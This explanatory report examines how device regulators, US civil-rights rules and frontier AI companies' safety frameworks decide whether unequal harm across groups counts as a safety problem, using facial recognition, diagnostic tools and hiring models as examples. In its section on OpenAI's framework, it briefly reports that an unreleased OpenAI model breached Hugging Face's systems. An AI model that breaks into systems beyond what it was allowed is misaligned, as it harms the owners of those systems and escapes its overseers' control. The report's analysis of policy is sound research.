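# Where institutions draw the line between AI safety and distributional harm

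## What "safety" can mean, and when unequal harm counts

In technology regulation, safety means keeping the risk of harm low enough that people accept it. Medical device regulators, legislatures, and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models all say they protect safety, but they disagree about which harms it includes. One disagreement concerns distributional harm, meaning harm that falls unequally across groups of people, whether or not the total is large. Institutions differ on whether a product is unsafe if it injures few people overall but most of the injuries fall on one group.

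Police in the United Kingdom use a product of this kind to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. Officers run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. When the right person was in the database, it returned a match in more than 99% of searches at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

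The laboratory also counted false positives, which are searches that return someone when the person sought is not in the database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the rates: 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. In 10,000 such searches, 4 would return a wrong result for white subjects and 990 for Black women. The analysts measured these rates at a lower-accuracy setting, which may not be the setting behind the 99% figure. Even so, a buyer cannot tell from a high hit rate who turns up in the results by mistake.

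### Harm, risk and safety

Engineers have settled terms for such judgments. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for writers of technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare fatal fault and a frequent minor one can both matter. Safety is the absence of intolerable risk, and a tolerable risk is one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

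Under this definition, a safe product still carries some risk. The guide advises drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because readers may take "safety" as a guarantee. The definition depends on a social judgment about what risk is acceptable, but it does not specify whose judgment counts. A population may accept a level of risk that the group bearing most of it would reject.

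The guide tells drafters to identify a product's likely users, including vulnerable consumers, whom it defines by age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Drafters should then estimate the risk to the affected user group and reduce any risk that is not tolerable. Read literally, this procedure favours assessing groups separately, but the definition of a vulnerable consumer omits race and sex, and the guide sets no numerical limit on risk. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the main risk standard for medical devices, uses the same definitions of harm and risk. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable level.

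In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad and a narrow use of the phrase "AI safety". In the broad sense, the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on biased algorithms belongs to it along with work on bioterrorism. In the narrow sense, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad sense, but observe that many researchers who would endorse it if asked follow the narrow one in practice. Their evidence is quotations from papers, websites and mission statements, which show that some prominent people use the narrow sense but not how common that use is.

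According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, even the broad meaning of "safety" largely excludes questions about legitimate power and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, since neither is mainly about reducing harm. An unequal result can therefore be wrong without being a safety problem in either sense.

### Four kinds of unequal harm

The word "bias" covers several different things, so it is too loose for comparing institutions. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, sorts the harms in more detail, and four kinds matter here.

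- **Unequal error rates.** A system makes more mistakes for some people than for others. In one comparison of speech recognition systems, the word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.
- **Unequal access to benefits.** Some people get less out of a product, or work harder for the same result. Speakers whom a voice assistant misunderstands change how they talk, or give up on it.
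- **Discriminatory decisions.** A system's output withholds a job, a home, a loan or a medical treatment, as when software that ranks applicants puts men's résumés first.
- **Demeaning content.** A system reproduces contempt for a group. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people.

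The engineering definition of harm covers some of these four kinds more easily than others. A missed diagnosis counts because it damages someone's health. A refused mortgage does not injure anyone in the guide's sense, and an insulting advertisement does only if effects on mental health count. An institution that defines harm as bodily injury can therefore cover unequal error rates without changing its definitions, but covering the other kinds requires a broader definition of harm or a different body of law.

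These kinds of harm also overlap. Poor speech recognition is a performance problem, but if an employer uses it to screen video applications, it can also keep someone from getting a job. Still, AI developers treat the kinds differently. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) scored the detail in developers' published reports from 0 to 3, rating biased or demeaning content separately from unequal performance. Anthropic averaged 1.22 for content and 0.67 for performance, while Mistral, a French developer, averaged 0.27 and 1.36.

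### A worked example

Suppose a diagnostic tool detects 92% of cases in a group that makes up 90% of patients, and 72% of cases in the remaining 10%. If the disease is equally common in both groups, 1,000 patients with the disease would divide as follows.

| Group | Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 828 | 72 | 8% |
| Smaller group | 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% |
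| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Overall detection is the average of the two rates, weighted by group size: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%. A sick person in the smaller group is three and a half times as likely to go undiagnosed as one in the larger group.

Now suppose a regulator requires 85% detection. An aggregate standard applies the requirement to the whole population, and the tool passes with 90%. A subgroup standard applies it to subgroup performance, meaning how well the tool works for each group separately, and the tool fails with 72%. The tool would pass if the subgroup standard required only 70%, so the result depends on the required rate as well as the population it applies to.

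The aggregate standard protects the smaller group very little. Detection in that group could fall to 22% before the overall figure dropped to 85%. If the group made up only 1% of patients, a tool that missed every case in the group would still detect 91% of cases overall.

A subgroup standard has difficulties too. A study with 100 sick patients would include about ten from the smaller group, and the tool would miss roughly three of them. At the larger group's rate, it would miss about one. A difference of two patients is weak evidence for keeping a product off the market, so a subgroup standard needs larger or deliberately balanced studies. If the standard limits the gap between groups but sets no minimum detection rate, a manufacturer could comply by making the tool worse for the majority. At 72% detection for everyone, the tool would miss 180 more people and help no one. Some formal criteria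 of fairness also conflict with each other.

Real systems show similar patterns. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test by Glocker and colleagues, who set each model's decision threshold so that the false alarm rate was 20% across all patients combined. At that threshold, performance in detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. The performance measure subtracts false alarms from correct detections, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 72% above. The test shows that averaging can enter before any regulator sees a result, when somebody tunes the tool to the whole population.

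*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model, CheXzero, with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. The model matched or beat the radiologists on three conditions, but its performance differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. Because the model and the radiologists read the same images, harder images alone cannot explain the model's larger gaps. In a larger collection from Boston, the model wrongly labelled women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 as healthy more often than others, and the rate was higher still for Black women. In a Spanish collection, the rate of missed findings differed between the sexes by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. CheXzero is a research model, so the study shows what a capable system can do rather than what a regulator has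 approved.

### Three places in an institution's rules

Once somebody has measured a gap like the one between 92% and 72%, an institution's rules can put it in one of three places.

Unequal harm can be part of a pass-or-fail test, and failing the test can stop or restrict the product. If the test set an 85% minimum for every group, a manufacturer whose tool fell short for one group would have to improve it or sell it only for the groups where it meets the minimum.

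It can be a reported item, a result that someone publishes or submits but that has no set consequence for release. The tool goes on sale with the 72% figure in its documents. A hospital may read the figure and buy something else, or never see it. A fine for failing to report does not change the classification, because the manufacturer can avoid the fine by reporting the result, even a bad one.

Or the gap can be out of scope, so the rules don't require anyone to measure it or act on it. In that case, nobody may have calculated the 72% figure. A harm outside one institution's rules can still fall within another's. For example, a company whose safety policy doesn't cover hiring is still subject to employment law.

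The same institution may use more than one of these classifications. It could make overall detection a pass-or-fail test, ask only that results by group be reported, and leave demeaning content out of scope. Each classification therefore applies to a particular harm under a particular rule.

The British police software comes closest to the reported item. The Home Office published the laboratory's findings, bought a new algorithm for testing and pointed to existing safeguards: a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match, and police treat matches as leads, not evidence. The findings did not automatically stop the searches. Police forces had earlier lobbied successfully to use the biased system, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition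 technology*. A pass-or-fail rule on false positives by group would have made that request harder to grant.

### Who decides

Medical device regulators have the most direct power over release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a device from sale. Manufacturers supply the evidence, panels advise, and the agency's Commissioner decides. Under the 2012 edition of the FDA's rule, a device is safe when its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective when it produces clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population". The diagnostic tool in the example could meet that standard, since 90% of the patients are surely a significant portion. The riskiest devices need full approval, but many others need only clearance, which is permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already sold.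 The pulse oximeter, a fingertip sensor that measures blood oxygen less accurately on dark skin, reached hospitals under this system.

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, largely judge their own products. Within the limits governments impose, a company's leadership decides whether a model is ready and can delay, restrict or cancel it. Many of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. They also publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. Because the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, it can move a harm from one part of its rules to another.

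Legislatures write the definitions that regulators, prosecutors and courts apply, and they set the penalties. They can ban a use, require permission before release, or require only that a company disclose certain facts. They can also cover mass-casualty dangers in one law and discrimination in another, with different enforcers for each. Legislatures seldom judge individual products, so their power over any single release is indirect, but their definitions bind even companies that would have chosen different ones.

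### What the evidence can show

Laboratory and hospital measurements can establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but they can't explain why an institution allowed the product. The best measurements change one thing at a time. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same 286 cases with the patient's stated race and sex varied. Plain instructions produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and instructions to reason step by step produced none, so the gap depended on both the models and how people used them. Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found lower accuracy on darker skin, in community clinics and on smartphone images.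 Where those conditions overlap, part of a difference between groups may come from the setting.

Audits of published test results give a closer view of how institutions behave. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology software gave both patient numbers and performance for a demographic group. A figure may be missing because nobody ran the test or because somebody kept the result private. Published figures may also come from poor tests. Reuel and colleagues checked whether developers reported evaluations, not whether the evaluations were sound.

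Funding records show what organisations pay for under the name of safety. They bear on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that a field's boundaries shape its research priorities and determine whose expertise policymakers hear. If a funder's grants match its definition of safety, the definition may have shaped its priorities, or the funder may have settled its priorities first and chosen the definition afterwards.

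Histories of stopped or restricted products are the most direct evidence of which harms lead to action. They are also the most selective, because a product that a company abandons before release may leave no public trace. A withdrawal that follows harm to a particular group may also owe as much to a lawsuit, press coverage or a change of government as to any definition of safety.

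## What medical device rules count as unsafe

Section 860.7 of the US device regulations sets out the FDA's tests for safety and effectiveness. A safe device's benefits must outweigh its risks, and an effective device must produce results in "a significant portion of the target population". Neither test mentions race, sex, age or any other demographic category, so whether a device that works badly for one group counts as unsafe depends on how the FDA interprets the general wording.

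### What the wording permits

The effectiveness test doesn't set a number for "a significant portion". A device can qualify even if it does nothing useful for people outside that portion. If detection in the smaller group of the worked example fell from 72% to zero, the diagnostic tool would still work for nine-tenths of the target population. The phrase doesn't require the remaining tenth to be a random mix of patients, so they could all have dark skin.

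The safety test counts injuries as well as missing benefits, but it does not specify whose benefits may offset whose risks. Read literally, it lets health gains in a large group outweigh injuries in a small one. The FDA rule also calls for evidence of "the absence of unreasonable risk of illness or injury", which could protect a small group in serious danger. But the FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), a guidance document for reviewers and manufacturers, has since defined that phrase narrowly. It treats a risk as unreasonable if no set of reasonable patients would accept it for a probable benefit. One willing set of patients therefore makes the risk reasonable, even if another set faces worse odds and would refuse.

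Both tests judge the device in its intended uses, when it comes with adequate directions and warnings. This gives the agency some room to protect a group without rejecting the product. If reviewers learned that the tool failed in the smaller group, they could ask for a warning or limit the target population to the larger group.

They would first have to learn of the failure, and the rule relies only on "valid scientific evidence". Isolated case reports do not qualify, although the agency may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. This keeps anecdotes from deciding cases, but it is harder on small groups, because when few members of a group use a device, the first signs of trouble are likely to be isolated reports. The rule's criteria for a well-controlled study include sex among the variables on which the treated and control groups should be comparable, but a study can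 meet that criterion without reporting a separate result for women.

### Weighing benefits against risks

Under the 2019 guidance, reviewers weigh the type, size, probability and duration of each benefit against the severity, probability and duration of each harm. For diagnostic devices, the harms of wrong results include missed treatment after a false negative and unnecessary treatment after a false positive. Unequal error rates are therefore a safety matter in device law, at least in principle.

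The guidance measures the probability of a harmful event as the proportion of the intended population expected to experience it. This favours judging a device by its risk across all patients combined. If a device injures one in five members of a group that makes up 5% of patients, and nobody else, the probability of harm across the intended population is 1%.

FDA reviewers may also consider how the size of a benefit varies across a population. If they can identify the subgroups that benefit, the agency may approve the device for those subgroups only. In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, nobody can predict which patients will benefit from an implant for a severe chronic disease. The patients have tried every other treatment, and each has a 75% chance of a substantial benefit and a 1% risk of death from the surgery. The FDA would probably approve the implant because the disease is severe,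 there are few if any alternatives, and most patients in the sponsor's data would accept those odds.

Among 1,000 such patients, about 250 would have surgery without a substantial benefit. The outcome is unequal, but every patient faces the same odds beforehand. But if most of the 250 belonged to one ethnic group, the agency could narrow the indication, the label's statement of the patients and conditions the device is for. Detecting that pattern takes a study that reports results for each group, which section 860.7 does not require.

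### Routes to market and inherited gaps

How closely the FDA examines a device depends on its risk class. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main review routes.

| Route | Usual devices | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk (class III) | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective |
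| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on the market | Benefits that outweigh the risks, given suitable controls |
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk (mostly class II) | Substantial equivalence to a device legally on the market |

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, the first in 1995. Most came through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, on intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The 2019 guidance on weighing benefits and risks covers the other two routes to authorisation.

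This kind of comparison can carry an old disparity into new devices. Suppose the predicate is the tool with the 92% and 72% detection rates, and its maker calculated only the overall rate of 90%. A new tool with the same rates would look equivalent to a reviewer comparing overall rates. Once cleared, the new tool can serve as a predicate for the next, so the gap could persist through several generations without anyone having decided that it was acceptable. The pulse oximeter is the best-known device where this may have happened, because manufacturers long tested its accuracy across all volunteers pooled together. This example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

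An AI device can be equivalent to a predicate that does not use AI, provided the two have the same intended use and the AI device does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device that was never trained on data cannot make errors that come from unrepresentative training data. A reviewer could treat such errors as raising a different question of safety and effectiveness, which would rule out the comparison, or as an ordinary performance issue.

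The agency could break the chain through the De Novo route. When it classifies a new type of device this way, it can set special controls, which are requirements for every later device of that type. If these included a minimum detection rate for each group, that rate would be a pass-or-fail test for later devices.

### Bias in the FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) proposes asking makers of AI devices for results by group. It defines AI bias as a potential tendency towards systematic error, sometimes unforeseeable, that can affect safety and effectiveness "within all or a subset of the intended use population". The subset may be a sex, an age group, a type of hospital or the users of a particular scanner. Because the definition concerns incorrect results, it leaves out a tool that is equally accurate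 for everyone but doctors use to treat people unequally.

This can be called a safety problem because a good average can hide a bad result for one group, as in the worked example. The draft says that poor performance in some groups "could make the device unsafe for use in those groups". That comes close to a subgroup standard, though with the modest consequence that the finding may affect which patients the device is for. The draft goes further when it recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, an aim that Section 860.7 does not contain.

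The FDA regards AI devices as especially prone to unexpected gaps in performance because models learn from correlations that may be unrelated to disease. If every photograph of a melanoma in the training data includes a ruler, a model may learn to detect rulers. If one scanner produced all the images of diseased patients, the model may learn to recognize that scanner's images. These errors can affect demographic groups differently when the groups attend different hospitals. A model may also use a patient's demographic group as a shortcut if that group had more disease in the training data. Test data with the same flaw would not reveal the problem, so the draft recommends testing on data from sites not used in development and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

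The requested analyses cover performance by:

- sex, age, race and ethnicity
- disease variables, such as severity or subtype
- clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera
- conditions of use, including the user's skill where relevant, and the device's configuration.

Under the draft, manufacturers should report performance for important subgroups in the labelling, with confidence intervals. If users can choose among operating points, such as a more or less sensitive setting, manufacturers should give subgroup results for each one. This matters because a threshold that works well for the whole population may work badly for one group, as the chest X-ray research showed.

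The statistical requirements are lighter. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a subgroup needs enough patients in it to support the claim. Otherwise, the study only needs to include "reasonable numbers" from each group, so that the results have some meaning. If a study included 25 sick patients from the smaller group and the tool detected 18, the estimate would be 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 86%. The tool might be missing almost half of that group's cases, or it might meet an 85% requirement. A manufacturer whose data include no demographic information can explain why, justify omitting the analysis, and describe how it has controlled the resulting risks.

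The draft sets no minimum performance for any group and no maximum gap between groups. It asks manufacturers to define success criteria for a study's main outcomes in advance, but those outcomes can concern the whole population. Subgroup performance is therefore mainly something manufacturers report, although a reviewer who sees a bad result may ask for more information or a narrower indication. Even reporting would be a change for many companies, because few validation studies of radiology software have published results by demographic group.

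The draft guidance is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. That would remain true of a final version, and this draft's cover page is marked "Not for Implementation". Manufacturers must still show safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence, and the guidance describes the evidence reviewers expect.

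### Where the draft stands

*Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two large trade associations argued the draft was at least somewhat redundant with existing guidance. Their argument has some merit for subgroup reporting, because the FDA already had guidance on reporting device results by age, race, ethnicity and sex, and the draft refers manufacturers to it. But overlap is a weak reason to object if companies have not followed the earlier guidance.

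For fiscal 2026 the FDA put the document on its B-list, which it finalises only if resources permit, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The A-list of final guidances in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* omits it. On 1 October 2026 the FDA made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 and put its pulse oximeter guidance in the second tier, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency accepted comments on these priorities until 30 November. The list is a statement of intent, and the subgroup recommendations could still change before the final version.

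The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images. As of June 2026 it did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was open for comment until 19 October 2026, and the FDA's web page describes it as neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, under one idea in the paper, the agency may accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Small groups supply the least data before sale, so their results are already the most uncertain. Some gaps between groups would therefore probably come to light only after patients had used the device, and only if the monitoring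 recorded each patient's group.

### International, European and British definitions

The draft guidance refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the main risk standard for medical devices, and to a companion document that applies it to machine learning. ISO 14971 uses the engineering guide's definition of harm, which covers damage to property and the environment as well as the illness and injury that the FDA weighs. Its definition of benefit includes public health as well as an individual's health, so a manufacturer can count gains across a population.

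The standard lets manufacturers decide which risks to analyse separately. A company could list "missed diagnosis in patients with dark skin" as a separate hazardous situation, estimate its probability within that group and apply its acceptance criteria to the result. The standard also allows a company to list "missed diagnosis" once for all patients, but that company would not notice the gap between 92% and 72%.

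The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also balances benefit against risk. Its first general safety and performance requirement says that risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient and compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. On paper this is stricter than the American test, because a favourable balance alone is not enough. A manufacturer that could cheaply improve detection in the smaller group would find it hard to argue that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. Clinical investigation plans must also address how well the study population represents the target population, but the regulation sets no general minimum for performance in each ethnic group. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some medical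 AI.

*Equity in Medical Devices*, an independent review commissioned by the United Kingdom and chaired by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead, appeared in March 2024. It covered AI-enabled devices, optical devices such as pulse oximeters, and scores that estimate disease risk from a person's genes. The review started from differences between groups and examined whether they led to worse care, whereas ISO 14971 and the EU regulation start from risk and leave any consideration of groups to the manufacturer. It also took a broader view of bias than one limited to incorrect results, since it held that bias can enter at any stage, from the choice of a problem to a product's use in hospitals.

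The government welcomed the review in its response the same month. It noted that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the British device regulator, was asking applicants to describe how they would address bias in new devices. This request may lead a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, but it does not set a limit on how unequally a device can perform and still be sold.

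### A civil-rights duty on hospitals

In the United States, a different body of law covers the organisations that use these tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of its regulations applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" (*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024, in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations). Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through their use of such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect in May 2025, about ten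 months after the duty not to discriminate.

The rule is broader than device law in that it covers tools that are not devices, including some that are not software. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives the example of a triage flowchart. But a hospital's specific duty under this section to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. The duty covers a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race, but not a chest X-ray model that takes only the image, even if it misses more disease in Black patients. The general prohibition on discrimination still applies to that model.

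Enforcement also works differently. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, can order a hospital to remedy discrimination and can start proceedings to suspend its federal funding. Neither step stops the manufacturer from selling the tool elsewhere.

Section 92.210 was still in the regulations on 16 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided parts of the 2024 rule, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health* (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions. The department confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force.

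A later rule may weaken the section without changing its text. *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from the health policy organisation KFF, covers a 2026 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The rule eliminated disparate impact as a way of establishing discrimination under that law. A practice has a disparate impact when it burdens one group disproportionately, whether or not anyone intended it. Unequal error rates in AI are nearly always of this kind, since developers seldom intend a model to perform worse for Black patients.

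Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination, and some of its enforcement mechanisms, from Title VI. If HHS interprets the two laws the same way, it will be much harder to show that a hospital discriminated by using a tool with an unintended racial gap. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk would be less affected by that reading, because a hospital can breach them by making no reasonable effort, whatever its motives. However, those duties do not cover the image-only model.

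### Harms outside device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review them. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include software for hospital administration, general wellness and electronic patient records. The Act also excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A program that allocates appointments according to how much each patient is likely to cost could greatly harm poorer patients, but it would probably be excluded as administrative support.

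The FDA judges a device's safety by weighing its health benefits against the illness and injury it may cause, without considering price. A scanner that only wealthy hospitals can afford may therefore be safe. Access is a harder case because the agency's usual remedy, restricting a device's use, can make access worse. If the FDA restricted the diagnostic tool to the larger group, patients in the smaller group would no longer receive false reassurance in 28 of every 100 cases, but they would also lose the 72 correct detections. They would benefit if their doctors had a better method. Otherwise, the restriction would replace unequal error rates with unequal access.

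A hospital can also use a well-made device unfairly, by offering it to some patients and not others or by choosing an alert threshold that suits most patients but fails a few. The manufacturer can supply subgroup results for every setting, but the hospital chooses the setting. Device law barely regulates that choice, so it falls mainly under section 92.210 and other civil-rights rules. Insults from a medical chatbot, like the demeaning advertisements, would count in the safety test only if they caused illness or injury.

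## What frontier AI companies' frameworks count as unsafe

A frontier AI company mostly has to satisfy a policy it wrote itself, rather than an agency, as a device manufacturer does. Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed all twelve against 65 criteria, describe them as approaches to managing catastrophic risks. A company looking for catastrophes has no reason to test whether a model treats one group worse than another, unless the unequal treatment could itself become a catastrophe. Two of the twelve companies, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Cohere, a developer that sells to businesses, also cover discrimination in their frameworks.

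### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the usual procedure. OpenAI first chooses a danger and writes a threat model, an account of how AI could lead to severe harm in that area. It then sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become real. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools they had in 2021.

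Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study by outside experts.

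If a model crosses a High threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These could include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, or limiting access to trusted customers. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development, and the framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones. The committee recommends a course of action, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

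Models must pass a pass-or-fail test for dangerous capabilities, but the company that wants to sell the model decides whether it passes. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

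### What the three largest developers track

Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow the same general approach, with different details. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for external review. Notes on the original safety levels are now in an appendix.

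Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. The April 2026 update added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement but found that the company still relied on its own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

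| Framework | Dangers | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | "Severe harm": thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons and automated research, among others | "Catastrophic risks"; the 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples |
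| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misaligned AI and automated AI research | "Severe risks" from models' high-impact capabilities |

OpenAI's definition sets a very high bar based on total casualties, regardless of who they are. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people, all from one ethnic minority, would fall short of the "thousands" it requires, while an attack that killed 5,000 people at random would qualify. A pathogen that killed mainly old people would also count if it killed enough of them, but the definition would not treat the harm as more severe because it was unequal.

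OpenAI's entry in the table may soon change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The aims OpenAI gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) were to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models can do, and none of them concerns discrimination.

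### Hiring and lending under OpenAI's criteria

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. To check whether discrimination would qualify, this section applies them to a general-purpose model that hundreds of employers and banks use to rank applicants, and that ranks people from one ethnic group below equally qualified people from others.

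| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Meets it, if the harm is severe |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Disputable |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm | Fails on deaths, disputable on money |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about with the tools of about 2021, at that scale or cost | Probably fails |
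| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Fails |

A model can learn from past decisions that disadvantaged a group, give the group's members lower scores, and repeat the error wherever an employer or bank uses it. Applicants can get away from one biased manager by applying elsewhere, but they may face a widely used model again at the next employer. Whether this causal path leads to severe harm depends on the third criterion.

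Whether the harm can be measured is harder to settle. A tester can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, much as researchers varied the stated race and sex of radiology patients. This would measure the model's bias on those applications, but the harm also depends on how employers word their instructions, how much weight they give the score and whether anyone checks it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, which is a problem for a system used in many contexts. Still, a hiring test would be no less direct than measures OpenAI accepts for other risks. For example, to estimate how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, OpenAI tests whether it can help troubleshoot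 laboratory work.

Hiring and lending decisions would almost never cause the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that would meet OpenAI's severity threshold, so discrimination would have to qualify through economic damage. If the model cost a million people $20,000 a year each in lost pay, their losses would reach $200 billion in ten years, which is arguably enough. But most of those jobs would go to other people, who would gain roughly what the rejected applicants lost. The economy as a whole would lose only the difference in how well the two groups did the work, or $1 billion a year if that difference were 5% of the pay. OpenAI does not specify whether "economic damage" means the losses of the people harmed or the net loss to the economy. If it means the net loss, discrimination could hardly ever qualify, however large it became, because it mainly moves income from one group to another.

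Employers and lenders discriminated long before frontier AI, and many already used software to sort applicants in 2021, so this harm fits the novelty criterion poorly. The criterion has some flexibility, though. Cyberattacks are not new either, but OpenAI tracks them because AI could make them cheaper and far more numerous. Someone could similarly argue that a general-purpose model makes automated ranking affordable for more employers. That argument is reasonable for cost but weaker for scale, since a few vendors already sold screening software to many large companies.

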